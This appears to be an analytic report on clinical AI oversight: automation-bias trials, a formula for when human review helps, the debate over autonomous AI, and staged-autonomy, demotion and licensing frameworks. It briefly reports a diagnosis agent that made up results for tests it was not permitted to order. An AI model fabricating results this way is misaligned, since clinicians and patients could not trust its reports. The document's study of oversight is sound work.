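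Training doesn't seem to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

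Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points. The faulty-advice group received sound advice on half its cases, so if the errors caused the whole gap, scores on the other half must have been about 28 points lower. But every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice left them worse off than no advice.

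In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

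Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the questions where a source seemed to support CORA may also have been harder. Still, adding sources to a recommendation may not make reviewers more sceptical.

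Other experiments have found anything from a small effect to a very large one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

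At the other extreme, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers found only 12 observations in which a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the model's error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The second figure is more useful for judging how well people check.

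### Review that is too fast

The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. A clinician who must approve 120 renewals an hour has 30 seconds for each. That may be enough time to read the prescription, but probably not to open the chart and check whether a potassium test is missing.

Evidence on time pressure is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested its effect on pathology experts as they estimated whether tumor cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert abandoned a correct judgment to follow incorrect AI advice. The share was about the same with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when the experts had to hurry.

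If a clinician approves every decision without reading it, the error rate is the same as it would be without review, although the record has a clinician's name beside every prescription. A high rate of agreement between physicians and a system, which Utah's pilots measure, can therefore come from an accurate system or from inattentive reviewers.

Reviewers can do better when they see how accurate the advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without this information.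 Because the ratings came from other models, reviewers who rely on the light could still miss an error that all the models share.

### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also reject advice that was right. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch a share *d* of its errors, and they wrongly override a share *f* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

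The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 renewals, catching 60% of the AI's errors and overriding 3% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 100 wrong, they catch 60 and leave 40. They also override 27 of the 900 correct decisions, for a total of 67 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.7%. If the AI gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewers catch 12 and leave 8, but they override about 29 of the 980 correct decisions, so review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.7%.

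Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), about 4.8% here, where *d* is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions they could wrongly change.

This calculation counts every wrongful override as an error, which is often too harsh. A clinician who changes a correct three-month renewal to a one-month renewal causes some inconvenience but probably no harm. If only one override in three does harm, *f* is in effect 1%, and review of the better system lowers the rate of harmful errors slightly, from 2% to 1.8%. The formula also counts all errors equally, although the benefit of catching 12 overdoses could easily outweigh the harm of 29 unnecessary delays.

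*d* and *f* may also change as the AI improves. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may stop looking for wrong ones, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot. Either change would make review less useful than the formula predicts from the reviewers' earlier performance.

We can fill in the formula with the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so *d* was about 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so *f* was about 10%. The combined error rate was 17.4%, much lower than the physicians' 29.2% without CORA, but they would have made fewer errors by accepting every answer CORA gave. These were multiple-choice questions, and answering one is a different task from approving an order. Still, the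 example shows that clinicians can make fewer errors with an AI than without it, but more than the AI would make alone.

Clinicians can review only the decisions the system is least confident about. In the earlier example of escalation with well-calibrated confidence scores, the system makes 7 errors in the 700 requests it would handle alone and 43 in the 300 it defers. Suppose reviewers again correct 60% of errors and introduce errors into 3% of correct answers. If they check all 1,000 requests, about 49 errors remain, hardly better than the 50 without any review. If they check only the 300 deferred requests, about 32 remain, because they spend their time where errors are common.

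### The argument for AI alone

An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, takes this reasoning much further. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians working with AI. They write that having people correct the AI is then "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

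Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports claims that AI already matches or beats physicians at getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. It also reports a prediction that AI will be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030. It sets out two explanations for why physicians would get in the way. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The other is deskilling, which leaves physicians less able to recognise when the program is wrong.

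In an interview, Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). By the formula, reviewers who catch 60% of such a system's errors would help only if they overrode fewer than about 6 in every 10,000 of its correct decisions, and few reviewers are likely to be that restrained.

But the formula doesn't support the essay's general rule. Suppose physicians alone err in 15% of cases and the AI in 10%. The AI is consistently better, but the reviewers in the earlier example would still lower its error rate to 6.7%. Whether review helps depends on whether people catch the AI's errors, and a less accurate person can do that if they make mistakes on different cases. So the rule has to rest on evidence about how physicians behave.

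Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Both companies could gain if regulators allowed care without a physician. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow there. The Khoslas' interests are a good reason to look closely at the studies behind the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

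The broadest of these is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. According to Medical Economics, pairing the two improved results when the people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those findings are averages across many kinds of task, and at least 20 of the experiments were medical, though no exact count is given. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. That is evidence against expecting a benefit from review, but it does not show that review causes harm.

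The essay also relies on *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The physicians could consult GPT-4 but were not given a finished diagnosis from it to approve or reject, so the trial measures how well they used the tool more than how well they would supervise it.

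Later trials have had similar but less dramatic results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician did. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

epocrates also points to an inconsistency. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a combined analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4, whose 92% they cite, is now an old model too. They make one exception to their own rule, for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

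### How physicians replied

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies cited in the essay were simulations instead of blinded trials, and that some contradicted its conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which draws on a Wired article. He also pointed to a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. This is a serious problem for the case for AI alone, because a model that diagnoses well from a neatly written case may do much worse when a worried patient leaves out the important symptom.

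In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but their preference doesn't show that a physician's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate, which is the claim Emanuel and colleagues dispute.

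Topol wrote on X that the claim that AI may outperform doctors is unproven because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel largely accepts this, and told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He attributes this to a lack of rules for liability, regulation and payment, which makes such studies hard to run.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) concedes more than most of the critics. Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, expects AI to learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors had thought only people could do. But Wachter still finds the essay too optimistic about technology, because physicians do much more for patients than diagnose them and choose treatments. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco,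 instead draws caution from medicine's decades of experience trying to improve the quality of care.

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that Parsons and Rodman, two of the physicians who ran the GPT-4 trial with Goh, agree that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They would still keep clinicians accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Their argument supports having a clinician responsible for a patient's care more strongly than it supports having one approve every refill, since a clinician can take responsibility for a treatment plan without checking each prescription under it.

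### Microsoft's simulated cases

Two months after the essay, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), released alongside a paper in *Science*, reported that the company's AI had far outscored physicians at diagnosis. The system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

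All of the cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model that has the full case reveals each finding only on request, and makes up a plausible result if the original article doesn't include the test. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians who checked 508 of the replies found only eight potentially problematic, so the simulation seems sound, though it leaves out the examination, the patient's own account and everything that happens after the diagnosis.

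Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that physicians in the earlier study scored about 20% partly because they couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues. In the new study, allowing references raised physicians' score from 22% to 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). They still worked alone, though, and in practice a generalist with a baffling case would call a specialist.

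These scores compare an AI with physicians, but they don't show what would happen if a physician reviewed the AI's diagnosis. According to the formula, when an AI is wrong in 17% of cases, review helps only if the share of right diagnoses that physicians override is less than about a fifth of the share of errors they catch. Physicians who catch 20% of its errors could override no more than 4% of its right answers. Physicians who would have solved only 36% of the cases alone may find that difficult, although checking a suggested diagnosis is easier than thinking of it.

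Evidence from real patients is closer to practice but shows a smaller gap between AI and physicians. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 2026 study that used records from three stages of care for 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The AI's diagnosis was right or nearly right 67% of the time, compared with 50% and 55% for two physicians. The AI had no effect on anyone's treatment. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

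### What happens to patients who wait?

Approving every decision takes clinicians' time, which is scarce in many health systems. Carvalho and colleagues, who are sceptical of replacing doctors, describe a shortage of clinicians that leaves patients "languishing on waiting lists". Current care also has errors, and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) calls diagnostic error a major source of harm to patients. Emanuel admits that how often doctors miss a diagnosis is poorly known, so any comparison of an AI with current care relies on an uncertain error rate.

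In one trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. With standard care from a physician, it took more than 56 days. Adjusting one drug is a narrow task, much closer to renewing a lisinopril prescription than to making a difficult diagnosis.

The harm from delayed approval can be compared with the harm from errors. A hypothetical clinic gets 1,000 renewal requests a week but can review only 800, so 200 patients run out of their drug. Renewals are wrong 2% of the time with review and 4% of the time with the AI alone. If a clinician must approve every renewal, 16 patients get a wrong renewal and 200 get none. With the AI alone, 40 get a wrong renewal and nobody runs out. Approval prevents 24 wrong renewals but causes 200 lapses, so it is worth having only if a wrong renewal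 does more than about eight times as much harm as a lapse. That may well be true if the lapse is a week without lisinopril, but it is much less likely if the lapse is a week without insulin.

Clinical AI should be compared with a doctor when the patient would otherwise see one in time, and with no care when the patient would otherwise run out of medication or wait months. A patient whose clinic answers messages the same day gains little from a system that answers in a minute, and loses a clinician's check. Public arguments often switch between the two comparisons. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in September 2026 that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Many patients cannot get a second opinion, and for them AI could be an improvement without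 being better than every doctor.

Comparing AI with no care has its own risks. Hiring can ease a shortage of clinicians, but a health system that accepts AI as better than nothing has less reason to hire. It may also give AI to patients who could have seen a doctor, because AI is cheaper. Wachter has predicted that physicians with AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". If so, poorer patients would bear most of the errors that AI makes on its own.

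A clinic can make the comparison for each request. It could give clinicians two working days to review a prescription renewal, then let the system send a short supply at the recorded dose if the blood tests are up to date and the patient has reported nothing new. The system would act alone only when no clinician was available in time and the patient would otherwise run out of medication.

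## How do staged-autonomy frameworks decide what a system may do?

In staged autonomy, a system's permissions widen step by step as evidence of its reliability accumulates. One narrow permission, for example, is to send a short supply of medication when no clinician is free. Each stage should have a gate, a stated condition the system must meet before it moves up, and the clinic also needs a rule for moving it back down. Most published frameworks list the stages, but far fewer define the gates, and hardly any include a way to withdraw a permission.

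### From cars to clinics

Levels of autonomy came to medicine largely from driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, summarises them as running from help for the driver, through automation that needs a person ready to take over, to full automation within defined limits. These limits, called the operational design domain, might restrict a car to motorways in good weather.

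In 2020, Bitterman and colleagues proposed a similar scale for medical AI, which people had usually classed as either assistive or fully autonomous. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary from their Harvard programme, describes the scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who watches for problems and responds to them, whether a clinician is available as backup, and the range of patients and conditions it covers. Bitterman and colleagues also wanted developers to test a system's safety as an assistant before anyone evaluated it acting alone, which is a simple form of staging.

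Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, added the question of who is responsible. Their scale runs from level 0, ordinary care without AI, to level 4, in which the AI acts with no human backup. At level 2, the AI changes drug doses while a doctor continually checks them, and the doctor is responsible. At level 3, the AI changes doses without continuous checks and calls a doctor when it is unsure, so it has to be able to recognise its own uncertainty. Responsibility at this level passes to the AI, which leaves open which person or company would answer for a wrong dose.

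Festor and colleagues were developing software to treat sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, and wanted the safety evidence to match the intended level of autonomy. Such evidence is hard to get for sepsis because doctors have no agreed best treatment to compare the software with, and letting it learn by trial and error on patients would be unethical. A dose can also improve blood pressure immediately but harm the kidneys days later. A lisinopril renewal is much easier to judge because the dose is already in the record.

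### A rule-based core and three levels

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, April 2026) sets out one of the fullest proposals for staged autonomy in clinical AI. It describes a design but does not report a trial of it. At least two of its three authors work for healthPrecision, a company in New York.

The design has four layers. The bottom layer is a set of fixed clinical rules, which staff can audit. In the second layer, an AI assistant built on a language model compares the rules' output with the patient's circumstances. It uses stable facts, such as diagnoses and allergies, and recent events, such as new messages, with outdated material removed. The third layer sends cases through tiers of models. Cheap models sort the cases, mid-range models screen them, and the most capable models judge only the ambiguous or risky ones. Clinicians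 make up the fourth layer and review whatever is still unresolved or too serious to leave to a model.

For a lisinopril renewal, the rules might propose 10 mg, and the assistant might then raise an alert because the patient's message mentions a pregnancy. In this design, the language model mainly checks the rules' decisions, whereas in most clinical agents the model makes the decisions.

The tiers reduce the number of false alarms that reach clinicians. If a mid-range model flags 500 of 10,000 renewals and only 50 have a real problem, a clinician who reviews all 500 will find nothing wrong with 450 of them. If a stronger model first clears 400 of the false alarms, the clinician has at most 100 cases to review. But the stronger model may also clear some of the 50 real problems, and the clinician would never see them.

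Zabolotnii and colleagues give the assistant one of three levels of authority. At level 1, monitoring and alerting, it looks for discrepancies and flags them but takes no action. At level 2, it can also propose alternatives, decide which cases are most urgent and help prepare messages to clinicians, and people review its output. Level 3 is still not full autonomy, but the assistant can act directly in clearly defined cases under continued supervision. They give no example of such a case, but sending a prescription renewal at the recorded dose would seem to fit.

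A system moves to level 2 after "sufficient confirmation of reliability" and to level 3 after "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". The paper proposes 16 measures based on metrology, the science of measurement, and would have a clinical AI tested against reference cases and retested regularly, as hospitals do with their instruments. Several of the measures are relevant to instability and escalation, such as the share of responses that stay the same when someone rewords the input, and the gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy. But the paper leaves "acceptable threshold values" to later work, so two hospitals could adopt the framework, get identical results and still disagree about whether their systems were ready for level 3.

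None of the 16 measures directly counts hallucinations or omissions. One measures how many escalations needed a higher tier, and another how many false alarms each tier removes, but none measures how many real problems a lower tier failed to pass on. A system that escalated only the most obvious cases could score well on the first two while missing most of the dangerous ones.

Zabolotnii and colleagues would also watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. They don't specify what should happen to the system's authority if they find it.

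### Three frameworks compared

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) is a US nonprofit that evaluates health technology. In February 2026, it published four levels of autonomy for prescribing blood pressure drugs, following a workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. In July, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels for medical agents, mainly those that work with medical images.

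In the table, "Authority" refers to the levels from Zabolotnii and colleagues, "Prescribing" to those from PHTI and "Agents" to those from Zhu and colleagues.

| Level | What the system may do | Who reviews, and when | What evidence unlocks it | What lowers it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority 1 | Flag discrepancies | Clinicians respond to alerts | None stated | Not applicable |
| Authority 2 | Propose alternatives, rank cases, help prepare messages | People review all outputs | "Sufficient" confirmation of reliability | No rule |
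| Authority 3 | Act directly in clearly defined cases | People supervise, with no timing stated | "Convincing" confirmation of safe, stable behavior | No rule |
| Prescribing 1 | Display blood pressure trends | A clinician makes every decision | Possibly a retrospective review of whether its output was appropriate | Not applicable |
| Prescribing 2 | Recommend dose changes | A clinician approves each change beforehand | None stated for this level | No rule |
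| Prescribing 3 | Tell patients to change their dose, using an approved algorithm | Clinicians step in if a reading crosses a safety threshold | None stated for this level | Safety limits may tighten if adverse events rise |
| Prescribing 4 | Start and adjust prescriptions | No clinician oversight | Possibly prospective monitoring with explicit safety limits | Safety limits may tighten if adverse events rise |
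| Agents 1 | Answer queries, suggest findings, fill in report templates | A clinician confirms every decision | None stated | Not applicable |
| Agents 2 | Plan tasks, use tools, present combined results | A clinician reviews results before clinical action | None stated | No rule |
| Agents 3 | Run a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up | People handle exceptions | None stated | No rule |

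PHTI comes closest to providing a way to reduce a system's autonomy. Participants in its workshop wanted minimum safety limits that could become stricter if patients had more adverse events. Stricter limits might stop a system from changing doses for some patients, but they would not return it to the level where a clinician approves each change.

The same level number can also mean very different things on different scales. An agent at level 3 of Zhu and colleagues' scale handles a whole workflow with minimal oversight, which they believe no current system fully achieves. A level 3 agent in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) only drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign. A hospital whose vendor advertises a "level 3" product needs to ask which scale that refers to.

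### How does a system earn a level?

Many scales only describe what a system does at each level. This helps a hospital and a vendor agree on what a product may do today, but not on whether it should do more next year. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) offers the principle that demonstrated reliability, not assumed readiness, should drive progress, but a hospital would still have to decide what counts as demonstrating reliability.

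Ye and colleagues go further and match the type of evidence to the level of autonomy. A system that explains or summarises needs tests of whether its claims are supported. One that recommends treatment also needs tests of its reasoning and calibration, and an agent that prepares orders also needs tests of how safely it uses its tools. Problems at one level carry over to the next, so an agent that prepares orders can still hallucinate as a summariser does. Ye and colleagues do not say what scores a hospital should require on these tests.

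Xu and colleagues combine four levels of autonomy with tiers of risk and suggest minimum controls. An agent that can act, for instance, should have access only to the tools it needs, pass rule-based checks before each action, and let staff undo its actions where feasible. These controls make a system safer at its current level, but they don't show that it is ready for the next one.

A rule for moving between levels can be quite precise. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose one for AI agents in general. Both work for a company called Pheo. Of earlier scales, they write that "those taxonomies describe the levels; we specify the transition conditions between them". They grant autonomy separately for each skill and divide its outputs into windows of equal size. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The skill moves up only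 if:

- the current correction rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier,
- the current correction rate is at or below a set limit, and
- a person authorises the move.

If the organisation has a validated way to score quality automatically, enough outputs must also pass that test. Suppose each window holds 200 draft renewals and the limit on corrections is 2%. Clinicians corrected 12 drafts (6%) three windows ago and 3 (1.5%) in the latest window. The system meets both numerical conditions, and someone must now decide whether to give it more autonomy.

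Taken literally, the rule would never promote a skill that needed no corrections in either window, because a rate of zero can't fall. That is easy to fix, but Weber and Taneja themselves raise a harder problem, which is that inattentive reviewers also make few corrections. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

A skill automatically loses a level if its correction rate rises above another limit or its inputs become too unfamiliar. But once a system acts alone, people step in only for exceptions, so they make fewer corrections even if the system makes as many errors. A clinic that used this rule would need clinicians to keep checking a random sample of prescriptions, or the correction rate could stay low while the system got worse. Weber and Taneja's small pilot compared ways of improving the quality of an agent's text and did not test the rule for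 moving between levels.

### Permission is a separate choice

A system's capabilities alone do not determine what a hospital should let it do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency and argue that developers can also choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this idea into a procedure. They work for ExxonMobil, so their examples come from the oil industry. Reviewers first rate a system's capability from 1 to 5, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether people could undo it and who would be accountable. If not, they consider a lower level. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

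One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at 4 but allow it only level 3 autonomy, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields. They rate its capability at 3 but allow it only to give advice, because nobody can reverse a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well.

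A hospital could make the same distinction by letting a model send lisinopril renewals for adults whose blood tests are up to date, but only draft them for everyone else. A higher score on a medical benchmark would not automatically change either permission. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, describe an agent as more ready for the clinic when developers add cooperating agents, more thorough reasoning and more tools. Those additions make an agent more capable, but they can also give it more ways to cause harm.

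According to Zheng and colleagues, an organisation can raise or lower a permission without reassessing the system's capability. That may not be safe in a clinic, because a system can behave differently when its permissions change. The diagnosis agent that Bedi and colleagues tested made up results for tests it had no permission to order. A hospital that takes a permission away should therefore test the restricted system too, and make sure it hands cases to a clinician when it can't proceed.

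### Automatic demotion

The clearest rule for losing an autonomy level comes from software development. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (October 2026), both at Intel, proposed five levels for agents that write code, each with its own evidence requirements. An agent earns a level for one class of tasks at a time and loses it automatically if a measure passes its limit, for example after a model upgrade.

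One measure is how often some check ran after an agent edited the code, among tasks the agent marked as complete. The proposed target for agents that build on each other's work is at least 95%. In 45 sessions by one developer, the figure was 42.2%. This figure includes checks that the code failed. The prototype only observes agents, so nobody has yet used it to promote or demote one.

A clinic could apply this idea by running the system several times on a fixed set of old renewal requests after every model update, and withdrawing its permission to send prescriptions if it made more errors than before. Problems that arise in daily use would be harder to detect. A coding agent can run a software test in seconds, but a missed potassium test may cause no visible harm for months.

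Feng and colleagues and PHTI differ on whether an updated system needs new approval. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate lapses if the developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its setting, though renewal could be quick after a minor change. PHTI describes an approach in which a regulator or purchaser evaluates a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, and the company can then update its model without a full resubmission, subject to continuous monitoring. This approach makes sense if fixed rules set the dose and the update doesn't change them. But an updated model may misinterpret a message that the old one handled correctly, and monitoring would detect this only after the new version was in use with patients, so letting the certificate lapse is the safer default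 for clinical agents.

Demotion also requires enough staff to take over the work. If a system that sends 700 prescription renewals a week loses permission to do so, clinicians have up to 700 more to approve each week. A clinic that cut staff while the system was handling renewals will be tempted to let it keep sending them.

### One system, several levels

Shujaat classifies dental AI by task rather than by device, because one system may interpret a scan, plan a treatment and carry out part of it at different levels of autonomy, which a single level for the whole system can hide. Shujaat also ties each permission to a clinical operating domain, which covers the setting, the type of patient, the procedure and how long people have to reverse a mistake. Planning a series of orthodontic aligners leaves time to correct an error, but drilling into bone does not. Nobody has validated this framework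 yet, and Shujaat presents it as a starting point for discussion.

Other approaches replace the ladder with separate ratings. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers clinical robots, recommends reporting what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves or overrides it. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2017 technical report on medical equipment describes autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. An infusion pump executes a dose that a doctor selected, while a diagnostic agent may select a diagnosis but execute nothing. A ladder has to rank the pump and the agent, although they can harm patients in different ways.

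Later stages can also add new types of patient. Participants in PHTI's workshop disagreed about whether to begin with low-risk patients, which is safer, or high-risk patients, who could benefit more. PHTI's report suggests that a tool tested first in low-risk patients should move quickly to high-risk ones. But a system that handles 1,000 healthy adults well may fail patients with kidney disease, so each new group needs its own gate.

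### Does the top stage have to be the goal?

PHTI considers progress toward its two highest levels necessary to get the full value of AI, because only about one in four US adults with high blood pressure has it under control and clinicians have limited time to approve changes. These are reasons to want more autonomy, but they don't show that the systems are ready for it. PHTI also treats randomized trials of its two lowest levels as part of the growing evidence for the higher ones. Clinicians make or approve every decision at those lower levels, so the trials provide little evidence about what happens when they don't.

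Others doubt that the top stage should be the goal. Festor and colleagues question whether AI with no human backup would ever be desirable in healthcare, and Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the lowest three of their five levels. *Beyond autonomy* would rule out full autonomy for high-stakes decisions.

If a clinic assumes that a system will eventually reach the highest stage, it may treat a failed gate as a delay and keep adjusting the system, or the gate, until the system passes. It may also lay off reviewers before the evidence supports doing so. The clinic could avoid this by choosing a final stage for each task in advance. For lisinopril renewals, the final stage could let the system send prescriptions at the recorded dose while clinicians check a sample afterward. For a patient's first prescription of a blood thinner, it could let the system write only a draft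 that a clinician must approve. The clinic could change a task's final stage later, but someone would have to justify the change.

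## Could clinical AI be licensed in stages, as clinicians are?

Doctors must pass exams and work under supervision before they treat patients alone, and an outside board can withdraw that permission. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed licensing clinical AI in much the same way. Licensing could supply two things that most staged frameworks lack: requirements for advancement that the developer doesn't set, and a body that can withdraw permission.

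### How a doctor earns independence

In the United States, a future doctor earns an accredited degree, passes the three-step US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and works as a resident, a doctor in supervised training, usually for three years or more. Residents move from prospective to retrospective review at a pace that depends on how well they have done and how dangerous the task is. For example, a new resident might have to discuss a lisinopril renewal with a senior physician before sending it, but two years later the senior physician may only read the note afterward.

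Some limits remain after training. Hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform and can suspend that permission over safety concerns. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants work within a defined scope, often under an agreement with a physician. State medical boards investigate complaints and can order retraining or revoke a license.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) traces this system to the late nineteenth century, when American patients faced unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. The Flexner Report of 1910 showed how much medical schools varied, and reformers then set common standards. Bressman sees similar disorder in clinical AI, where companies choose their own benchmarks and promise to study performance after launch.

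### A residency for software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical AI as a medical device, and most of the tools it has cleared do one narrow job. Bressman and colleagues think device rules fit generative AI badly, and *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises their reasons. The rules assume that a product stays the same after review, that its label can list every use and that one manufacturer controls it. A general model changes often and may be used for tasks as different as reading scans and dosing drugs. It may also combine one company's base model with another company's additions.

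The alternative has five parts, according to Dattani and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The developer applies for a license for the base model, which must pass standard tests of each skill it needs.
2. The model goes through a "residency", a supervised pilot in nationally accredited centers.
3. The license names the functions the model may perform, for which patients, with how much autonomy and under what supervision.
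4. Each health system decides which of those functions to allow, monitors the results and can switch the model off.
5. The developer reruns updated tests every year, and a licensing board can demand a fix, put the model on probation or revoke its license.

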